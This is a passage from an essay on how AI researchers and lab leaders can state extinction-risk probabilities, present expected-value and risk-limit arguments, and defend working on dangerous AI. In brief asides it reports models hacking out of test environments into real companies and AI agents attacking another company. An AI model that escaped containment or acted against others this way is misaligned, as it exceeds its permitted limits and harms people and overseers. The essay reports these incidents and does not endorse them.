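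van der Bles and Schneider, in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the exercise with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A numerical range made the statistic seem slightly less trustworthy and had no effect on trust in its source. A second study, with 2,309 people, found a similarly small effect for projections of future COVID-19 figures. Saying only that uncertainty existed, without putting a size on it, could lower trust in both the number and the source.

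The experiments don't show that a researcher can safely say "10%, give or take 5" about extinction, because a range around an unemployment rate is a different kind of range. Unemployment has a true rate, which statisticians estimate from a sample, and the range describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. The Politico poll's margin of error works in the same way. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 2.2 percentage points for 2,064 people. A larger sample would narrow it, and anyone who repeated the poll could check whether the new result fell inside it.

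The probability of extinction from superintelligence can't be measured as a frequency, because nobody has a sample of civilisations that built it. A personal probability instead describes how strongly the speaker expects extinction, given what the speaker knows. It already expresses uncertainty, so putting a range around it adds less than listeners may think. If a researcher is torn equally between 5% and 15%, their probability for any single decision is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15% = 10%. The range is still useful for showing how easily new evidence or a good argument would change the researcher's mind. But a listener used to opinion polls will probably think that someone measured the risk and found it to be between 5% and 15%.

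COVID-19 projections are a little closer to estimates of extinction risk from AI because they concern the future, but epidemiologists build them from counts of past cases and can check them against new counts within weeks. At most, these cases probably suggest that speakers would lose less trust by saying "about one in ten, and that's my own guess" than by saying "nobody really knows, but it could happen". That is a reasonable guess from similar cases, but it still needs testing on statements about extinction.

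All these studies measured trust when people read a number. Forecasters are also judged after the outcome is known, but forecasts of extinction are hard to judge this way. Suppose one researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, another gives 0.1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is alive ten years later, the first researcher had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. The observer's confidence in the first should therefore fall from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%, so the observer has gained almost no evidence about which researcher had better judgement.

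The public is unlikely to reason like this. Many people will remember that a scientist said AI might kill everyone and that it didn't happen. A speaker can prepare for that by saying first that survival is the most likely outcome, and by also forecasting nearer events. Nolan reports that models had already hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. A researcher could give a probability that this will happen again within a year, and do the same for a dozen other events. Others could then check whether events the researcher gives a 10% chance tend to happen about 10% of the time, although this wouldn't show that the extinction figure is right.

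### The parts of a usable statement

A listener needs seven things to make sense of a probability of extinction. The sentences that newspapers quoted from Hubinger's post included some of them.

| Part | What the listener needs to know | Hubinger's post |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What exactly would happen | AI kills all humans |
| Time span | By when | Within the next decade |
| Conditions | What the speaker assumes about safeguards, laws and rivals | Not stated |
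| Owner | Whose estimate it is | His own |
| Basis | Where the figure comes from | Not stated |
| Spread | What other experts think | Colleagues share the belief, but no figures |
| Conclusion | What the speaker thinks should be done | Not stated |

**Event.** Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disagrees with Hubinger about the risk but credits him with being clear about which event he means. Lambert complains that people discussing "existential risk" often mean very different things by it. Reporters also describe the event inconsistently. Axios gave Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% as a chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg gave the same figures as a chance of catastrophe. The mathematician Timothy Gowers defines "x-risk" at the start of his essay *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) as meaning only extinction by AI.

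Even experts' estimates depend on how the question is worded. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so logically the second figure can't be higher than the first. Describing a specific way the disaster could happen probably made it easier to imagine.

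**Time span.** Coxon wrote of "the end of the decade", which was about four years away, and Hubinger of the next ten years. To compare such figures, a listener has to convert them. If the risk is the same every year and comes to 10% over ten years, the chance of surviving each year, multiplied by itself ten times, must equal 90%. The yearly risk is therefore

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%.

A constant annual risk that gives a 10% chance of extinction over ten years is slightly more than 1%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. At that rate, the risk over four years is 1 − 0.9^0.4, or about 4.1%, so someone who agreed completely with Hubinger could have told a journalist "about 4%" when asked about the end of the decade. Leaving out the time span can cause much worse confusion, since a listener who took 10% to be the annual risk would calculate a 65% chance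 of extinction over ten years.

The constant rate simplifies the calculation, but it is probably wrong for AI. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that Hubinger considered the current risks low. If the risk were only 0.1% a year for the first five years, it would have to be about 2% a year for the next five to reach 10% in total. Policymakers would then have some time to act before most of the danger arrived.

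**Conditions.** Maxwell's summary also says that Hubinger gave a 10% chance of AI killing everyone "without proper safeguards". His quoted post contains no such condition, and adding it changes the meaning. Suppose that he thinks there is a 50% chance that safeguards fail, a 20% chance of extinction if they do, and no risk if they hold. His overall figure is then

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%.

A reader who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% if safeguards fail, and that safeguards have a 50% chance of failing, will arrive at an overall risk of 5%. Given the same chance of failure, "a 10% chance" and "a 20% chance if safeguards fail" describe the same belief.

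Giving both figures is often better than giving the total, because the audience can see what would reduce the risk and can disagree about one part at a time. In this example, halving the chance that safeguards fail would cut the total to 5%. Paul Christiano used this form without numbers when he wrote, according to Axios, that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment. A reader who thinks nobody will build superintelligence soon can accept that sentence and still be fairly relaxed.

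A speaker who talks about reducing the risk should also say "percentage points" when they mean that. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That is correct if they cut the probability by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If they cut a 10% risk by 0.1% of itself, it would fall to 9.99%, and they would save about 800,000 lives in expectation.

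The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that Hubinger gave a personal estimate and that the company had issued no forecast. He had written "I personally think", but headlines called him an Anthropic researcher, and many readers will have assumed that he spoke for Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks also described what their colleagues believe. Such reports are useful evidence about the companies, but speakers should keep them separate from their own estimates, because colleagues who talk every day don't form their views independently.

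An extinction figure might come from a mathematical model, a survey, an argument with several steps or a feeling. Most are informed guesses, and a speaker loses little by admitting it. The number of digits should reflect how uncertain the estimate is. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gives a figure about five times the 3.38% that Robins had published just over a year earlier. An estimate that can change that much in a year doesn't justify two decimal places, and "about one in six" would have conveyed as much. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is too vague, since it is equally true of someone who believes 11% and someone who believes 90%.

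The Next Web noted that many serious researchers put the risk far below Hubinger's figure, some at effectively zero. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. At the other end of the range, Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. A speaker who leaves out this spread makes a contested judgement sound like the view of the field. Giving the spread of estimates is also more honest than saying "10%, give or take 5", because listeners can tell what the range measures.

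**Conclusion.** Coxon urged researchers at AI companies to think about whether to keep their heads down or demand different conditions. If a speaker doesn't state a conclusion, listeners may assume the worst about their intentions, as Newport's reaction shows. A speaker who concludes that 10% is low enough to continue building AI also risks the trust penalty. Someone who works for an AI company will also have to explain why they keep building AI.

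A researcher at an AI company might combine the parts as follows. The wording and figures are invented, except for the survey results.

> I think there is about a one-in-ten chance that AI kills every human by September 2036. I think our safeguards are as likely to fail as to work, and if they fail I'd put the chance of extinction at one in five. This is my own judgement, not my employer's, and it doesn't come from a model. In one survey the typical AI researcher said 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and some people I respect think the risk is close to zero. I don't think any company should train a stronger model until outside testers have confirmed that people can shut down the current one.

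That takes about forty seconds to say aloud, which is fine for an interview but too long for a headline. If the speaker has room for only one sentence, the event, the time span, whose estimate it is and the conclusion seem most worth keeping: "My own guess is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone by 2036, and I want governments to stop companies training stronger models until outsiders can test the current ones." The word "guess" partly explains what the number is based on. Reporters will often cut the sentence further, so it helps to put the qualification in the same clause as the number, where it is harder to remove.

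### Giving the number or withholding it

Some people think no wording can make these figures acceptable. Gold argues that stating a probability amounts to claiming expertise. Calling it a guess weakens that claim, but perhaps not by much, because the speaker's job title still gives listeners reason to think the guess is a good one. Researchers also have no agreed method for estimating the probability, so if one says 20% and another says nearly zero, they can exchange arguments, but no procedure requires either to change their estimate.

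Lambert thinks estimating the odds of annihilation is useless, but that less extreme disasters, such as AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, deserve serious debate. He worries that the September episode pushed people towards the extremes, and that those who want to build AI faster will now dismiss every safety concern as the delusion of "doomers". He may be right, but the polls above can't settle it because they measured fear and trust, not whether people had stopped listening to more modest warnings.

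The first argument for stating a probability is honesty. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% but publicly mentions only "some risk" knowingly lets one listener assume 1% and another 50%. Numbers also make comparison possible. Robins's two figures are absurdly precise, but they let readers see that his estimate had risen about fivefold in a year and ask him why. If he had written "fairly low" and then "still fairly low, but higher", readers would not have known how large the increase was.

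Stating a number also makes speakers accountable, which includes facing unpleasant criticism. Newport could attack Anthropic's employees so sharply partly because they had said something definite about the danger of their own work. Nolan points out that before a company sells shares to the public, it has to disclose its risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. If senior staff say "more than 10%" on social media, investors and regulators can ask why the company disclosed less in its prospectus.

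People who think AI may kill everyone choose their jobs partly based on how likely they think that is, and companies set policies partly based on similar guesses, even when nobody states a number. When an estimate has influenced a decision that affects the public, the public has a good claim to hear it, especially from lab leaders, who impose the risk. These leaders should give a round figure and call it a judgement. An advocate whose argument would be the same at 1% as at 20% has less reason to pick a number and can say, "I can't get it below one in a hundred, and that would already be too high." A researcher whose estimate swings from week to week could give its range, or admit to having no estimate worth repeating. Any of these is more informative than a precise figure that the speaker would not defend a month later.

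## Presenting an expected-value argument

A speaker who uses a probability of extinction to justify a decision also has to say how bad extinction would be, what the alternatives are and what downsides each would have. People who want more safety work often multiply a small probability by a very large loss and conclude that society should make large sacrifices to reduce the risk. AI companies use similar reasoning when they claim that the expected benefits of their work outweigh its risks.

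### Very large losses and calculated bets

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million or so at which US government agencies value a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. Spending won't remove the whole risk, so Jones also has to estimate how well it works. His rough formula for the share of national output worth spending each year is

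0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

The 0.01 means spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. The 1% is the risk, and 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life divided by what that person consumes in a year. Jones chose low inputs for this estimate, and his fuller model gives 15.8%. Neither figure includes any value for future generations.

The same arithmetic can support building AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises life expectancy when

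(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. That is the break-even point for a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom's model also allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk, it often favours a delay, typically of less than ten years.

AI companies tend to state their bets without numbers. *Core Views on AI Safety* says Anthropic's founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and were not confident that it would go well. Askell and colleagues give no odds for the company's calculated bet, but say humanity has to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

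In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He's right, and an expected-value comparison can account for this by giving each option its own probability of disaster. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. An outsider can't use that statement to predict when the company would stop without some idea of what evidence would change its mind.

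### An invented release decision

Suppose a company has a model that would save 7 million lives by speeding up medical research, but releasing it carries a 0.10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 0.10% of 8 billion, or 8 million. More safety work would delay the release and cut the risk to 0.08%, which is 6.4 million expected deaths. For simplicity, assume that no one dies because of the delay.

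| Option | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Balance | Under a 0.05% risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 8 million | 7 million | −1 million | Forbidden |
| Delay, then release | 6.4 million | 7 million | +0.6 million | Forbidden |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 | Allowed |

A company that decides by this calculation will wait and then release the model, but a company that forbids any release with a risk above 0.05% will not release it even after waiting, unless it finds a way to reduce the risk further.

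A speaker who uses these figures should explain that "8 million expected deaths" is not a forecast but a probability-weighted average of two possible outcomes, that the model kills nobody or that it kills everybody.

Small changes in the assumptions can also overturn the case for the delayed release. If waiting causes more than 600,000 deaths, the balance turns negative and the company should not release the model at all. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, so 600,000 is fewer than four days' deaths worldwide. The balance also turns negative if the speaker thinks that preventing future generations makes extinction even 10% worse than the deaths of everyone alive. The delayed release would then count as 7.04 million deaths against 7 million lives saved.

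For an outsider, the two companies differ most in how they will decide about future models. The company that calculates will accept any risk below 7 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.0875%, for this model. If its next model would save 20 million lives, it will accept a risk of up to 0.25%. To predict its decisions, an outsider needs its estimates of the risk, the benefit and every alternative, and the company can revise any of them. An outsider who knows that the other company estimates a model's risk at 0.08% can predict that the company will not release the model, however large the benefits.

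That predictability results in 600,000 more expected deaths here. The limit also allows some bad releases. A model with a 0.04% risk causes 3.2 million expected deaths, and the rule would allow it even if it saved only a million people. And a limit on each release doesn't cap the total risk. Twenty releases at 0.05% each add up to a risk of about 1%.

A company can combine the two methods by using a limit to rule options out and a calculation to choose among those that remain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) does something like this in a mathematical model of when a lab should pause. During the pause, the lab learns how to make later development safer, but people remain exposed to some danger. In one worked case, a twelve-month pause lowers the total hazard, H, from 1.386 to 0.511, which reduces the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), from 75% to 40%. Pausing is clearly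 better than not pausing, but a lab with any reasonable risk limit still could not resume development afterwards.

### Objections and replies

An audience may object that the result depends on a made-up number. Risk estimates for real models are not much more reliable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that they rely heavily on modelling and expert judgement, because there is little data from past incidents and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. Experts can be badly wrong even about a device they designed. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, in which the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. If the company in the example has underestimated its risk by the same factor of 2.5, the delayed release carries a 0.20% risk and 16 million expected deaths.

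The usual reply is that other people can check a calculation once the speaker has stated it. Jones lists his inputs and a range for most of them. A reader who thinks a 1% risk is too high can halve it and see the recommended spending fall from 15.8% to 8.3% of national output. Bostrom shows that the break-even risk drops from 97% to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. Checking shows which assumptions matter, but not whether they are true. In the release example, it shows that the decision depends on telling a risk of 0.08% from one of 0.09%, which nobody can do. A speaker who finds this should say that the calculation doesn't settle the matter.

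Switching to a rule removes only the need to estimate the benefits. The company still has to invent an estimate of the risk to know whether it is below 0.05%.

Another complaint is that tiny probabilities can justify anything. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging. A stranger threatens some enormous harm unless you hand over your wallet, and if the harm is large enough, handing it over has the higher expected value even if you think the threat is almost certainly empty. Arguments about extinction can have the same problem. If a speaker counts 10 quadrillion future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which could be used to defend almost any sacrifice.

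This is a good objection to some arguments about AI, but not to Jones's, which uses a risk of 1% and ignores future generations. A speaker can answer it in advance by leaving out the largest numbers and checking whether the conclusion still holds. The same test applies to enormous benefits, which can dominate a calculation as easily as enormous losses. Bostrom's 97% depends on people living for 1,400 years, but his 33% doesn't, and very few people would accept even that risk.

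Arithmetic does least to answer the objection that the people at risk never agreed. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who has to decide whether to undergo risky surgery. But the patient decides for himself, while a company that launches superintelligence exposes everyone to the risk, including those who refused. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. Investors can avoid the risks to them by not buying the shares, but the public can't choose whether to be exposed to the technology.

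Defenders of the calculation reply that refusing to compare doesn't remove the trade-off. If a new model could prevent millions of deaths, the people who die while it is unreleased didn't agree to that either. This is true, but it shows only that somebody has to decide, not that an AI company should. A lab leader will therefore do better to say who should decide than to defend the arithmetic again. Amodei accepts in his September essay that society must have a say in how people use AI, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

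### Choosing what to show

A speaker can show the full calculation, give only the comparison the decision depends on, or state a risk limit and explain how they set it.

The full calculation is best in a written report for readers who will check it. According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators did something similar when they worked out how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and they measured benefits by company revenue. Because the regulators stated this measure, Koessler and colleagues could object that revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

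The drawback is that listeners may remember one startling number and forget the assumptions behind it. Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online with a note recommending that readers not fixate on the specific numbers, and he warned that he had left out other important factors. People still objected strongly to the conclusion. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. A lab leader who reads out such a calculation also risks being trusted less.

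An argument is much easier to follow when it gives only the main comparison, such as "Waiting cuts the risk by a fifth, and patients still get the medicines." American nuclear regulators took this approach when they compared nuclear power with coal, which they regarded as its competitor, and the comparison was useful because people needed electricity from somewhere. The same approach would mislead people in the release example, because the company can also decide not to release the model. Waiting beats releasing now by 1.6 million lives but beats never releasing by only 600,000, so a company that mentions only the larger figure is hiding how weak its case is. An advocate asking for a delay has less to hide, because the advocate wants people to compare acting now with waiting.

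In aviation and nuclear power, such decisions are normally presented as risk limits. As Axios observed, almost nobody would tolerate a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor, and regulators allow nothing close to it. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For a member of the public, Britain's nuclear regulator calls a yearly risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

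Between two such limits, regulators often require companies to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This would help prevent the pointless risks that a single limit allows. If a cheap precaution would reduce a model's risk from 0.04% to 0.02%, the company would have to take it before releasing the model, even though the risk was already under a limit of 0.05%.

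The person who sets a limit has to explain why it is 0.05% and not 0.04% or 0.10%. Koessler and colleagues write that regulators choose limits by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying limits from other industries, or by comparing costs and benefits. Copying limits is the most common method, but it would not support the limit in the example. A 0.05% chance of killing everyone within a year gives each person a risk of five in 10,000, which is five times what Britain's nuclear regulator considers unacceptable. A reactor accident would also not kill everyone at once, and regulators usually set much stricter limits for accidents that kill many people. For an accident that kills 1,000, the acceptable probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country.

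It should also be clear which risks a limit covers. American regulators once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI company that allows a 0.05% risk from biological weapons and another 0.05% from losing control of the model has accepted a total risk of about 0.10%, and should state that total.

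The best argument for a limit is that a company has to choose it before it knows the result. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. A limit makes that harder, but it also gives them a reason to produce a lower estimate. A company that first arrives at 0.06% will be tempted to look for a mistake, and will probably find one. Regulators could make their own estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each assessor only one part of the problem. One might estimate the chance that a terrorist could obtain a pathogen with the model's help, and another the chance that the terrorist could then release it.

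Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a risk limit to decide anything by itself. They recommend using the limit to help set capability thresholds, which specify the abilities that trigger extra safety measures. A company would first choose an acceptable risk, then work out how a model could cause that much harm, and then identify the abilities the model would need. The company could then tell the public, "We won't release a model that can guide a beginner through making a pathogen unless we have safeguards that outside testers can't get around." Testers can check that far more easily than a probability. AI developers already prefer this kind of threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast it with the numerical limits used in aviation and nuclear power. But if a company doesn't state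 the risk behind its capability threshold, the audience has to guess how much danger the company accepts.

For a lab leader announcing a release decision, the limit should usually come first, with the calculation available to anyone who wants it. In the invented case, the announcement might read:

> We won't release a model if we think there is more than a 0.05% chance that it kills everyone. We put this one at 0.10%, or 0.08% after more safety work, so we aren't releasing it. We think it would save 7 million lives, and that releasing it after the safety work would on average save slightly more people than it killed, but our risk estimate could easily be wrong by more than that margin. If our estimate were 0.05%, the release would still save more people than it killed on average even if the true risk were one and a half times as high. We would rather a regulator set the limit, and we have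 published our figures so that others can check them.

Listeners can then argue with the limit itself. Someone might say that a margin of one and a half is too small, and that allowing for an error as large as Castle Bravo's would mean a limit of 0.035%.

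## Explaining why you work on a technology you call dangerous

A risk limit can explain why a company holds back a particular model, but not why it builds such models at all. In the thread announcing his resignation, Jacob Coxon wrote that people often respond to warnings by asking "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" He gave a separate answer for each of his former employers. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

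Samuel Marks, responding in a personal capacity, said AI developers continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. Coxon knew this reasoning well, and called joining the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack.

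The two men agree about what people at Anthropic believe, and they were in a good position to know. Neither account shows that the belief is true. Marks also mentions money, which a lab leader leaves out by talking only about reckless rivals.

### The argument in four premises

The replacement argument, set out in full, has four premises.

1. If we stopped, someone else would build the same technology about as soon.
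2. They would build it less safely.
3. Our taking part doesn't speed up the race.
4. The gain from our taking part outweighs the harm.

Small errors in these premises can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has a 40% chance of being the first to build superintelligence. Its version would carry a 15% risk of catastrophe, and any rival's version would carry 20%. If the company takes part, the total risk is

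0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 20% = 18%.

If the company stays out and a rival is certain to build superintelligence, the risk is 20%. Taking part lowers it to 18%. But if there is a 10% chance that nobody else would build superintelligence, the risk if the company stays out is also 18% (0.9 × 20%), and taking part has no advantage. The advantage also disappears if the company's presence hurries everyone so much that superintelligence becomes two percentage points more dangerous, whoever builds it. If both are true, taking part raises the risk from 18% to 20%.

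A speaker who claims that someone else would build the technology about as soon needs to know how far behind the rivals are and how they would react if the company stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage from November in which Dario Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Given those gaps, somebody else would very probably build the technology. But a few months could matter, since Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The gaps are also between companies that are already racing each other, and nobody knows how fast the others would go if one of the leaders stopped.

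Pauses provide a little evidence about that. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports Anthropic's view in June that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. Yet in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". Leading companies can evidently stop for a few weeks, but neither pause was long enough to show what rivals would do if a company stopped for a year.

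To test the claim that rivals would be less safe, outsiders need to compare every company using the same tests. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a critique, CA23 (2026) grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary ways. That is relevant, but good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about superintelligence, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has also had incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, though less severe. Joining the race may also change a company. As Coxon told Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The fair comparison is between a rival and Anthropic under that pressure, when it may be less careful than it would like to be.

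Every company can make this claim about the others, and at most one of them can be the safest. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar complaint in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He compares an openly nationalistic plan to win the race with a more thoughtful one, in which the safety-minded companies build dangerous AI early and use their lead to make it safer. He thinks the two plans are much the same, because the reasoning in both is that "we are the good guys" and must therefore speed up. If several companies reason like this, each makes it true for the others that someone else will build the technology.

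The claim that taking part doesn't speed up the race is the hardest for Anthropic to make, because its chief executive, Amodei, writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He argues instead that Anthropic makes its rivals safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

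In the invented example, if this influence lowered the rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk with the company taking part would be 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 18%, or 16.8%. The company could then add two percentage points to everyone's risk by speeding up the race and still do some good, since 18.8% is less than 20%. So the argument can still hold after Amodei's concession, but only if his company's good influence is larger than its bad one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that it is. He argues that by racing towards superintelligence Anthropic pushes others to do the same, and that even the standard it sets for them is far too low. He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully.

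Outsiders could test part of this by listing which safety practices rivals adopted after Anthropic did, and when. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of those practices. It would be harder to identify models that rivals rushed out because Anthropic was ahead, since companies rarely announce that they hurried. A speaker who lists only the good practices leaves out the harm Anthropic may have done by pushing rivals to move faster.

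Evidence alone can't settle the last premise, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Someone may accept that a company lowers the total risk and still think it wrongs the people it endangers without their consent. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that people who help build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. Nate Soares, who also warns about superintelligence, is less sure what is right in such circumstances. But in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he argues that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances. A company that says it is trapped in a race can therefore expect questions about what it has done to end the race.

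### Whether one person makes a difference

Employees can make the argument about themselves as well as their company. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl. The bandits feel guilty afterwards, so on the next raid each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice a single missing bean, so each bandit can say he made no perceptible difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry as before.

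Glover concluded that we should count a person's share of a harm even when the share is too small to notice. Suppose a thousand researchers together bring superintelligence forward by a year. Each accounts for about nine hours, and "my work hardly matters" excuses them no more than it excuses the bandits in Glover's example.

"Someone else would do my job" is a different claim, equivalent to saying that if one bandit stayed at home, another would take his beans. Glover accepted that someone who judges acts by their consequences can count this in favour of taking part, but only after considering side effects, such as a refusal's influence on other people. Coxon's resignation had a large side effect. Anthropic could presumably hire somebody else to train models, but that person would not have written a post that so many people read. Most people who resign get far less attention, though, and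 a safety researcher who leaves may also take useful skills away from a dangerous project.

Glover contrasted this reasoning with Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's statement in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. To someone who applies that principle to building superintelligence, what a rival would do is irrelevant, so a lab leader who offers them more evidence about rivals doesn't address their objection.

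### How being replaceable changes behaviour

Experiments suggest that people harm others more readily when they think the harm would happen anyway. Listeners therefore have some reason to be wary of the argument that the technology would be built anyway, and so do speakers who use it to justify their own work.

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech had students in Bonn choose between taking money and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy, but a laboratory no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The researchers paid to keep alive any mouse a student saved. When students decided alone, 45.9% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In that version, 72.2% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a market with several buyers and sellers,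 the figure was 75.9%.

A seller in the larger market could reason that another seller would take the deal, but a market also differs from a lone decision in other ways, such as letting traders share the guilt with a partner and see other people trading. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir revisited the question in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), they found no support for the idea that the market itself was the cause. The 2013 result is therefore weak evidence about replaceability.

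Falk, Thomas Neuber and Szech tested the idea more directly in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Some participants again decided alone about one mouse. Others decided at the same time in groups of eight, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. A member's choice matters only if the other seven all refuse. If 45.9% of people take the money, as in the earlier experiment, the chance of that is 0.541⁷, or about 1.4%. A significantly larger share took the money in groups than alone, and participants' beliefs about whether their choice would matter explained much of the difference. The same pattern appeared when donations to charity replaced the mice, and it grew stronger when people repeated the experiment.

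Members of these groups were usually right to think that refusing alone would save nothing. But that belief is true more often as more people reason that way. The companies racing to build AI may be in the same position.

A clear shared norm against an act can stop people from excusing it with "if I don't do it, someone else will." In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023), Bartling and Özdemir tested whether people use this excuse to justify a selfish act. Participants were more inclined to act selfishly when someone else could step in, but only if they did not share a norm that the act was immoral.

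People haven't agreed on a norm about building superintelligence. Many think it's plainly wrong, while others think it's a duty, and the replacement argument seems to work as an excuse when people disagree like this. An advocate who says "nobody should train a model they can't shut down" may therefore weaken that argument more than one who disputes how many months apart the companies are. This is a guess, since an experiment with small sums of money can't show how norms would affect a company with billions at stake.

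Being replaceable also affects how responsible a person seems to others. Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg, in *If Not Me, Then Who?* (2024), propose that people judge someone's responsibility for an outcome partly by imagining a replacement. The more likely the outcome would have been different with that replacement, the more responsible the person seems. Suppose a team wins a game, and one player had two possible substitutes, each of whom was free half the time. The chance that neither could have played was 25%. With four substitutes, the chance that none could have played would have been about 6%, so the player should get less credit. In three experiments, their model predicted people's judgments well, and better than models that considered only what had actually happened.

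Wu and Gerstenberg asked about causal responsibility for good outcomes, not about blame. If the pattern also holds for harms, observers may think Anthropic less responsible for the existence of superintelligence because OpenAI would have built it anyway. But they should think Anthropic very responsible for anything a replacement would have done differently. Anthropic says its rivals would take less care, so by its own account it would be hard to replace on safety. If its safeguards failed and people died, it could hardly defend itself by saying that another company's would have failed too. Blame also depends on what people knew, and a company that had warned of the danger could not claim it didn't know.

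### The charge of hypocrisy

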